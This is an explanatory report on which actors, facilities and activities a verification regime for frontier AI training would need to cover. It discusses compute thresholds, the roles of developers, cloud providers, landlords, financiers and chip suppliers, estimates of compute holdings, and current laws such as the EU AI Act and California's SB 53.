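# Which actors and facilities a verification regime for frontier AI training must cover

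## What is a verification regime for AI training, and what does its scope mean?

A verification regime for AI training is a system that a government or an international body uses to check whether AI developers follow the rules on how they build models. The rules might cap the size of a model, require safety tests at set points, or forbid some kinds of training. Some domestic laws already contain parts of such a regime, but international regimes exist only as proposals, most of them from research institutes. The scope of a regime is the set of actors, facilities and activities that its duties and checks cover.

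### Training runs and how to measure them

Current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. A training run sets those numbers. Chips pass text, images or other data through the network, calculate how far its output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this across an enormous dataset. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe training as the most computing-intensive part of developing a model. The amount of arithmetic grows with the number of weights, the volume of data and the number of times the developer reuses that data. Developers usually then adjust the model in smaller rounds of training (fine-tuning) and use it to answer requests (inference), which also requires chips.

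Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, defines one H100e as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A chip with twice that peak speed counts as two H100e.

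An H100 can reach roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another, so 4 × 10^14 is a fair estimate of what each delivers in practice. At that rate, a single chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which is about 2.9 million days, or nearly 8,000 years. About 29,000 chips working in parallel would finish in 100 days.

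The chip count also gives an estimate of the site's electricity use. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to the Nvidia specification that Sastry and colleagues cite, so each chip accounts for about 1.3 kilowatts and 29,000 chips for about 37 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) allows for cooling and electrical losses by multiplying peak power by 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 elsewhere, which brings the site to between 44 and 52 megawatts. That is about 6% of the roughly 800 megawatts that San Diego draws on average. The site for this one run would be an industrial building with cooling equipment and a heavy-duty grid connection.

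| Size of run (FLOP) | H100 chip-days | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Power of the servers | Power with cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 290,000 | 2,900 | 3.7 MW | 4.4–5.2 MW |
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 37 MW | 44–52 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 | 14.5 million | 145,000 | 184 MW | 221–258 MW |
| 10^27 | 29 million | 290,000 | 369 MW | 443–516 MW |

The row for 5 × 10^26 matches the largest training run known to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4. Outside estimates fit the conversion reasonably well. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI researcher says a 10^27 run would need at least 200,000 chips, "and likely more". With 200,000 H100s, such a run would take just under five months.

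These figures all assume H100s and a 100-day schedule, but the biggest sites use newer chips and don't need 100 days. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, would have a capacity of 1.4 million H100e in 2026. If the whole site worked on one job at the efficiency assumed above, it would complete a 10^26 run in about two days, which monthly inspections could easily miss.

### Reporting, monitoring and inspection

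*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules. This definition includes mechanisms that place quite different burdens on the party being verified.

Reporting is a duty to declare something. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, outlines a version in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The compute provider, the company renting out the AI chips, would confirm the notification before granting access to them. The board also warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks, since a declaration contains only what its author chose to include.

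Monitoring is continuous observation by cameras, power meters or devices on the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a thorough form in which equipment at the edge of a data centre records a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out. The operator must later show that the work it declared produces the same fingerprints. This method can expose secret work inside a known site, but it cannot find undeclared sites, a problem the paper leaves out of scope.

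Inspection means physical access to a site, where inspectors can count chips, trace cables and look for tampering. Visits can be routine or, if a site seems suspicious, "challenge" inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) catalogues the measures in eight proposals for international verification. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections and five include reports of compute use. Most of the proposals combine these measures, because inspectors need a declaration to compare with what they find at the site.

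### Convincing a regulator and convincing a rival

A domestic regulator works inside a legal system that it trusts. It can demand documents, question staff and take a company to court, and it has to satisfy only its own government. A treaty verifier must satisfy a rival state, which may suspect that the company and its government are cheating together. Domestic law alone does little to reassure that rival. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can show others its laws, and even its enforcement record, and still have great difficulty proving that it isn't secretly acting against them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that countries may in turn refuse to bind their own companies until they can see that their rivals have done the same.

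A treaty verifier also meets resistance that a regulator mostly does not, because the openness that proves compliance can expose military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use information about his security apparatus to attack his regime. A government may accept cameras in a commercial data centre but refuse them in one that its intelligence service uses.

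*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement that much of this debate assumes. It adapts a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks states' nuclear declarations. A "Prover", either a company or a government, tries to show that it complies, and a "Verifier", either a government body or a third party, tests the claim at regular intervals. Organisations that own or use large amounts of AI compute first declare, in confidence, which clusters of chips they have and what they run on them. The Verifier must then establish that the declared work took place as described, that the models, data and code meet the rules, that the declared chips ran no other large jobs, and that no large stock of chips exists outside the declarations. The framework leaves the punishment of violations to others.

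The four checks do not average out. A Prover intent on cheating will pick the check it is most likely to survive, so the regime is about as good as its weakest part. Suppose three of the checks would each catch a violation nine times in ten and the search for hidden chips only twice in ten. The regime as a whole then catches about two in ten, however good the cameras at the declared sites. (Baker and colleagues note an exception: small violations under several checks might add up to a large one.)

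### Three questions of scope

The scope of a verification regime is defined by whom its rules bind, which places its checks cover and which activities count. For example, a law might require every compute provider in a country to report any customer's training run above 10^26 FLOP. That law binds providers, covers their data centres within the border and counts training. It does not cover a developer that owns its chips, a defence ministry with its own data centre, a rented cluster abroad, or any amount of inference.

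That last gap exists in practice. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared current legal thresholds and found that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference compute. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under a threshold of 10^26, and then let the model use far more computation to answer each question. The model might then perform like a larger one, but the scope would be too narrow to impose any duty on the developer, even if it hid nothing. The paper cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists this route alongside three others: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, and expanding a model already trained.

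A scope that is too wide also fails, though more slowly than one that is too narrow. Epoch AI has warned that a threshold fixed in FLOP will cover a large number of models unless regulators raise it over time. The EU's AI Act, for instance, uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. A run of that size takes 2,900 H100s 100 days, but Colossus 2 at its projected capacity could finish it in about five hours. An inspectorate that had to examine every such run would spend much of its time on models well behind the frontier. An even lower threshold would cover universities and eventually home computers, which is why Sastry and colleagues want small-scale computing left out of governance altogether. Baker and colleagues set their threshold at thousands of high-end chips working for several months, partly because covering smaller runs would be intrusive and partly because methods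 that rely on sampling and approximation cannot easily distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

Frontier training runs keep growing, which argues for raising a compute threshold, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, which argues for lowering it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this second trend as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. Which way to move the threshold depends on the regime's purpose. It should rise if the regime exists to watch the most advanced developers, but if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, the threshold has to fall and the regime's scope widens every year.

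### Why most proposals start from chips

A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and chips, and a regime could in principle track any of them. The UN board and Sastry and colleagues favour tracking chips for largely the same reasons. Large training runs require them, and a large collection is hard to hide. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI compiles it largely from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, without the powers of an intelligence agency. Algorithms leave no comparable trace. Electricity use does, but Baker and colleagues reject tracking it because electricity has so many other uses.

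Chips are also countable, and their specifications are known. Harack and colleagues point out that because the stock of chips is finite, the larger the share that inspectors can tie to permitted work, the less remains for a secret project. Nobody can do the same calculation for data or ideas, because they are so easy to copy.

Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can refuse a user or cut off access. By contrast, the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Finally, very few firms make the hardware. According to the UN board, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories depend on, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. A verifier could therefore track new chips from a handful of factories.

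Of these advantages, the small number of makers looks the most vulnerable, because it reflects today's market and China is building its own chip supply. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates its capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for frontier chips infeasible for the coming years, which seems right. But a national chip industry that operated openly and refused inspectors would do similar damage to a verification regime.

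Larger sites are easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite detection starts to fail below about 10 megawatts. The 37-megawatt site in the worked example is well above that level, but it would fall below it if developers could get the same result from a tenth of the chips. Even when a site is visible, its appearance reveals little about the work inside. Sastry and colleagues note that most data centres also host ordinary computing, so someone has to report or measure what the chips are doing. Excludability is also limited. The UN board observes that a developer can rent chips in another jurisdiction, where the holder may have no reason to refuse.

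The ability to count chips should last longest, though what the count means will change. In five years, 29,000 H100s will probably be able to train a far more capable model than they can today. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime can indefinitely prevent violations that need only a fixed amount of compute. They propose the more limited goal of overseeing the frontier, where training runs are still large enough to check, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before much less compute is enough to produce them. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and while that continues, the newest models will come from very large sites.

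## Who takes part in a large training run, and whose chips are used?

The developer of a model often owns neither the chips used to train it nor the building that houses them. A frontier training run also needs a compute provider, a landlord, lenders, a chip supplier and usually some outside data contractors. One company may fill several of these roles. The participants keep different records and can stop the work at different points, so what a verification regime can check or stop depends heavily on which of them it covers.

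### Six roles in one run

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the easiest developer to follow because it had to describe its suppliers to investors in the stock-market prospectus it published in October 2026. Suppose it trains a model with 10^26 FLOP at a new data centre in Texas, using chips equivalent to 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

Anthropic would know the most about the run. It picks the design and the data, decides when the run starts and ends, and tests the result. Only Anthropic can total the computing used in the whole run, because each cloud provider sees only the work that reaches its own machines. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company has built software that assigns jobs among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, across several clouds. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists Anthropic's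 spending commitments as $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon, $31 billion to Microsoft and up to $86 billion to two smaller clouds, Nscale and Lambda. A regulator therefore needs the developer's own report, although the developer has the strongest motive to understate the total.

The compute provider knows who the customer is, how many chips they have and for how long, because it needs this information for billing. It also monitors power use and network traffic to keep the machines working. It does not normally see the customer's code or data. It can cut off a customer's access at any time, and no other outside party can halt a run as precisely.

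The building may belong to yet another firm. 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a round-up of Anthropic's deals, describes a lease with TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner that is developing a 401-megawatt data centre in Kentucky. A landlord like this knows how much power the tenant draws and who enters the site, but it cannot see the computation. It could stop a run only by cutting the power, which would stop everything else on the site too. Some of what it could report is already public, as Epoch AI's site estimates show, but its meter readings would also show when a quiet site became busy.

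Anthropic can't pay for all this out of income. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company lost $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years. Lenders and investors fill the gap, and they may end up owning the chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. A special-purpose vehicle (a company that exists only to hold an asset) would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, reportedly for sites in Texas and three other states. Augment had no public confirmation that the deal had closed. A lender that takes chips as security has good reason to keep track of them. It can refuse to fund a cluster, but it has little control over a 100-day job once the chips are running.

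The chip supplier knows how many chips it has shipped and to whom. Epoch AI points out that the immediate customer may be a firm that assembles servers, so the supplier's records don't always show where a chip ends up. Even so, a supplier may know about users who don't buy from it directly. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" had brought it meaningful revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, and Epoch AI thinks this was very likely OpenAI. A supplier can refuse the next delivery but ordinarily has no control over chips it has already sold. Some suppliers may also provide financing. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google, and Dina (2026) reports that Broadcom is backstopping a $63 billion chip deal as Anthropic's compute costs rise.

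Data contractors write examples, grade a model's answers or collect specialised material. Little public information about them is available. The best-known case is Meta's 2025 deal with the data company Scale AI, in which Meta hired Scale's chief executive at a cost of about $15 billion. A contractor knows what subjects the developer has ordered data on, which a compute provider ordinarily can't see. That could matter for a rule about a subject such as biological data. But the contractor can't tell how large the training run was, or whether it took place at all, and its only power is to stop supplying data.

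A law has to define these roles, and Anthropic's newest arrangements would complicate any definition. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, partners secure the land and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the capacity for $125.2 billion over five years. If a law regulates whoever leases chips to a developer, responsibility for the Texas site might fall on the special-purpose vehicle, which probably employs no engineers and can't read the machines' logs. It would be safer to regulate whoever operates the cluster, regardless of who owns it.

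### How much compute the largest developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five US developers were using at the end of 2025. The figures combine research, training and inference, so they measure each developer's total compute use rather than the compute used for any single training run.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% range | Main source of chips |
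|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The quality of the evidence varies a good deal, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) makes clear. OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI converts this to chips using the mix of models that Nvidia was selling. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending gives nearly the same answer, 1.64 million H100e. For Anthropic, the starting point is a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has published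 chip counts for its Colossus sites in and around Memphis. (The documentation gives it a slightly higher median of 635,000.)

DeepMind's figure takes more guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100e, and Epoch AI assumes that roughly 3.4 million were installed and running. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud division. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which comes to 46% of the installed compute, or just under 1.6 million H100e.

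The guesses matter because DeepMind's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Outsiders can estimate a company's total chips much better than they can estimate how it divides them internally. For a company like Google, a regulator would therefore learn little about frontier AI from a report of total chips, and would also need to know the internal allocation.

A verification regime needs to define "use", because otherwise two developers could file honest reports that a regulator couldn't compare. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run copies of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers. Anthropic pays for that compute and records all the revenue, while OpenAI did neither, at least before 2026. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting and estimates that this choice could change the totals by 10–25%.

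No source gives an equally careful count for late 2026, but the end-2025 figures are out of date. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that worldwide capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, about triple the year before. Because chips are also getting cheaper, Epoch AI expects both companies' computing power to roughly quadruple in 2026. If that happens, OpenAI alone will end the year with about 7 million H100e, more than all five developers combined used a year earlier.

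### Renters, owners and a landlord

The ranking by ownership is quite different. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in this data, because Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company. It also credits a data centre to the technology company behind it, even if outside investors own a share.

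OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity because large data centres have high upfront costs and cloud companies can build them more cheaply at scale. Forlini notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, competitors and customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies could put their own computing needs first, or learn enough about its business to shape their own strategies.

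Google and Meta own far more chips than their frontier labs use. Google rents chips to outsiders and runs AI inside search and other products. Meta has no cloud division, but it uses chips to run the recommender systems that choose which posts and adverts people see. These systems support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year, and some analysts estimated in mid-2025 that they used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs.

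SpaceX now both uses its own AI chips and rents them to other developers. It absorbed xAI, which had been the only large independent developer to own most of its chips. In May 2026 it rented all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Google then agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from October, and the start-up Reflection AI rented a smaller share. By mid-2026 Epoch AI estimated the two sites' capacity at 1.4 million H100e, with about 1.1 million left for SpaceX's own lab before subtracting Google's share.

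Colossus 1 went from one frontier developer to another without any chips moving. 龙 reports that either side can also end the Anthropic contract with 90 days' notice. A register that recorded each site's owner and main user once a year could therefore be wrong for months, long enough for a developer to complete several large runs. Changes of tenant need to be reported promptly, probably by both landlord and tenant.

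### Why most AI compute goes elsewhere

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to install. By these estimates, the five developers used 38% of that total. If installation takes six months, the world total falls to 12 million and their share rises to about half, though slower installation would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta.

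Smaller language-model companies and the many firms that run open-weight models, which anyone can download, probably use part of the remainder. Image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems also need chips. Training the next frontier model is only one of many uses for AI chips, and some of the others, especially advertising, are very profitable.

This other compute is still relevant to a verification regime because an owner could move a large block of chips from adverts to frontier training without buying anything. Meta's recommenders, for example, are large transformers, the type of network behind language models, and they run on the same kinds of GPU. It would probably be enough for owners to declare the chips and report when a large block changes its main use, so inspectors wouldn't need to watch every recommender system.

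Frontier developers' share of compute may also grow soon. In a deliberately simple example from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of world compute and grew a third faster than everyone else, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. A regime designed around today's shares could end up operating in a market where frontier developers hold most of the compute.

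### Neoclouds and sovereign AI

Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, known as neoclouds, are probably the largest group of chip owners after the hyperscalers. CoreWeave is the biggest, with 850 megawatts of active capacity according to Epoch AI. Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are also large, and there are at least dozens more. A rule that named only the hyperscalers would miss companies that already supply OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

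Neoclouds also rent to other clouds. Microsoft rents capacity from them and passes some of it on to its own customers. In early 2026 one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 45% of CoreWeave's revenue. If CoreWeave had to identify only its direct customers, it would report "Microsoft", and the regulator would not learn who was training what. The identification requirement has to cover every lease down to the final user.

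"Sovereign AI" is Nvidia's term for computing projects that governments outside the United States support to serve national interests. They made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies appear to own most of these projects, so they overlap with the neoclouds. A treaty that covered only state-owned facilities would miss most of them, but a law regulating companies would cover them if the host government was willing to enforce it against a project it supports. Governments do own some large GPU clusters, such as those that the US national laboratories run for science.

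### Where Chinese developers get their chips

None of the five developers is Chinese. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only the largest US developers so far, partly because Epoch's researchers know the US industry better. The leading Chinese labs build globally competitive models, so a regime for frontier training can't leave them out simply because they have less compute.

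Chinese labs draw on domestic chips, approved imports and rented capacity abroad. Huawei's Ascend line is the main domestic option, but it is hard to establish how much training it supports. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* searched developers' technical documents and found only one notable lab, Zhipu AI, that recorded training on Ascend. News outlets have widely reported that DeepSeek also trains on Ascend, but DeepSeek has not said so in its own model documentation. Many of the top Chinese labs have trained at least one model on Nvidia chips.

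The approved imports include chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to fit US export rules, such as the H800, H20 and MI308X, and chips they sold before the first controls in 2022. Epoch AI groups these with Huawei's chips under "China", meaning companies based in mainland China, not the Chinese government. It estimates smuggled chips separately. When Chinese companies rent data centres abroad, Epoch counts the chips under the foreign provider that owns them. A US licensing rule has restricted such rentals since November 2026.

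A verifier would need to ask different organisations about each source of chips. Nvidia, AMD and the US licensing office have records of approved sales. The operator of a foreign data centre knows its Chinese customer, or at least the company that signed the contract. Huawei, its buyers and the Chinese authorities hold the records for Ascend chips. As Huawei's share grows, other governments will learn less from their own companies and depend more on China's cooperation.

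### Compute providers as record keepers and verifiers

Because so many developers rent their chips, compute providers seem a natural place for some of the checks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out this idea in detail and compares providers to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. A provider could help secure models against theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers declare, and withhold chips from anyone who breaks the rules.

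Record keeping would be fairly easy because providers already hold names, payment details, chip counts and rental hours, and collect data on power and network use. They can calculate the most compute a customer could have used from billing data alone. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second performs 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. A customer with fewer than about 11,600 H100s could not reach 10^26 FLOP in that time, so the provider would have no reason to look further. Some training uses less precise 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the chip's peak speed and lowers the safe limit to about 5,800 chips.

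Above that limit, the provider has to find out what the customer is doing. Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to be recognisable because it keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, exchanging data in regular ways and sending little to the internet. They cite a classifier that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, but it was trained on jobs that researchers had mostly run themselves, on a small range of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool it. An error rate of one in twenty would also be high if each mistake led a regulator to investigate an innocent customer. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers first collect a declaration from the customer, then use the classifier to check it, and investigate unclear cases by hand.

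Providers can't yet confirm finer details, such as which data a customer used or whether it ran a safety test, without looking at confidential material. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which protected hardware proves a fact about a job without revealing its contents, will eventually let providers confirm these details.

Privacy is the obvious objection to making cloud companies monitor their customers. These companies hold sensitive information for millions of customers, and a duty to monitor them could become a tool of state surveillance. Heim and colleagues note that the US government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to access more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services. But they argue that monitoring would cover only the few customers with enough chips for frontier training. Nearly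 all of these are corporations, and data protection law mainly protects individuals. The provider would look at chip-hours and power use, not code or data, and could keep its records to itself unless it suspected a violation.

This answers the worry about ordinary users well, since a person who rents a few GPUs would never come near the limit. It is less convincing for large customers, because the size and timing of a training run are themselves commercial secrets, as Anthropic's warning about its suppliers shows. The problem is worse across borders, where a Chinese developer that rents from an American company would be giving a rival state a record of its progress. Heim and colleagues suggest that, among allies, the provider could report to the customer's own government. That seems workable between the United States and Britain but would do little for rivals that distrust each other's companies.

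A more serious weakness is that many developers have no independent compute provider. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for 52% of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025, nearly all of it from their parent companies. Much of the other 48% came from providers with a financial stake in the customer, including Amazon and Google in Anthropic's case, so only a minority of the total came from independent providers. Heim and colleagues insist that companies must not escape oversight by calling their use "internal", but recognise that a firm has little reason to report itself. They suggest whistleblower schemes, stricter supervision and direct inspection.

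A developer could also split a run among several providers so that none of them saw enough to raise an alarm. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a run ten times over the threshold would need more than ten providers, and that finding so many with enough chips would be very hard. That looks less reassuring now that Anthropic has openly made deals with at least eight: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale and Fluidstack. Training one model on scattered chips remains difficult, but providers would still need a confidential way to compare records on their largest customers.

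Providers should keep these records, because they mostly have them already and no one else can produce them. Providers are useful as verifiers where they are independent of the developer, but elsewhere a regulator has to do the checking itself. In both cases, the records are most useful when someone compares them with another party's. A developer's declared compute should fit within the provider's chip-hours, the chip-hours should be consistent with the building's electricity use, and the chips in the building should match the supplier's deliveries. A false declaration would then require several companies to lie consistently, which is harder when they have different owners.

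| Role | Information held | What it could stop | Duty it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Purpose, design, data, total compute across all sites, test results | The run itself | Notify before large runs; report total compute and internal allocation |
| Compute provider | Customer's identity, chip count, hours, power and network use | A customer's access to chips | Identify the final user; keep usage records; check declarations |
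| Building owner | Electricity use, cooling, tenants, physical access | Power to the whole site | Report meter readings and changes of tenant; admit inspectors |
| Financier | Contracts, construction schedule, chips held as security | Funding for future clusters | Disclose who owns and who operates the chips; make loans conditional on registration |
| Chip supplier | Number, type and buyer of chips shipped | Future deliveries | Report sales and resales; refuse unregistered buyers |
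| Data contractor | Subjects and volume of data ordered | Its own supply of data | Report orders in restricted subjects |

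## Whom do current laws and voluntary agreements cover?

Most current rules apply to the company that trains a model or offers it to the public. Cloud companies hold many of the records that could confirm what a developer says about a training run, but few laws require them to share those records. The table lists the main laws and agreements as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who has duties | Trigger | What they report, and to whom | Outside checks |
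|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Presumed systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | Notification, risk documents and serious incidents, to the European Commission | The Commission can demand documents and test the model |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety documents, to the public; incidents, to a state office | No inspections; the Attorney General can sue |
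| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Mainly large frontier developers | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Safety documents, to the public; incidents, to a state office | No inspections; the Attorney General can sue |
| China's filing rules | Providers of generative AI services to the public | A service that could sway public opinion | Security assessment and details of the algorithm, to the internet regulator | Regulators can inspect |
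| US chip-licensing rule | Chip exporters and overseas data centres | Roughly 760 H100s serving a company from China or another listed country | Licence application, to the Commerce Department | End-use checks, if the host country allows them |
| White House Accord | Six companies | "Frontier" models, with no number | Audit findings, to the company's own board | An auditor that the company hires |
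| Paris Call | Ten companies and six countries | No common risk limit | Shared alerts about serious incidents | Outside testing "where appropriate" |

### Laws that apply when a model reaches the market

The EU AI Act places its duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market, wherever that company is based. Most providers must keep technical documents that state the training compute in FLOP and the known or estimated energy use. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute.

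The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Because the guidelines tell providers to estimate the total compute before the main run begins, the Commission may hear about a run before it starts. Unless it persuades the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk, the provider must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

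These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office can demand documents, appoint outside experts and test a model directly, with access to the source code if necessary. But testing a model's capabilities doesn't reveal how many FLOP were used to train it, and the documents that report this figure come from the provider.

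The EU AI Act generally doesn't cover a model that its developer never puts on the European market. It also excludes AI used solely for military or national security purposes.

China's rules also depend on public release and use no compute threshold. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Regulators may inspect the service, and the provider must then explain the source, scale and type of its training data. No US state has an express power this broad. But the measures exempt companies and research institutes that don't offer their models to the public in mainland China, so a lab could complete a very large training run for its own use without filing anything.

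### State laws that reach unreleased models

California's SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a developer can be covered before training ends. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Governor Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

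California's law has two tiers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report about each new model, with its release date, intended uses and restrictions. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report how it applied that framework to each new model. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

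Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. This second duty is the law's main advantage over the EU's approach, because a developer can't avoid it by not releasing its best model. However, the law doesn't require notice before a training run begins, and the public may not hear of a model until its release.

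The revenue threshold protects small companies, but it doesn't reliably identify who can train a frontier model. A start-up with a few billion dollars from investors and no product could pay for a 10^26-operation training run and still fall in the lower tier. It would also face less pressure to comply, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Even for them, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of what they spend on compute.

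How well SB 53 works will depend on how California applies it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, which companies the policy should cover, how much detail their frameworks need and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

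So far this arrangement relies much more on trusting developers' reports than on checking them. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report violations, but it creates no inspectorate. The state would probably learn of a false report from a whistleblower or an accident. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California must get better at evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

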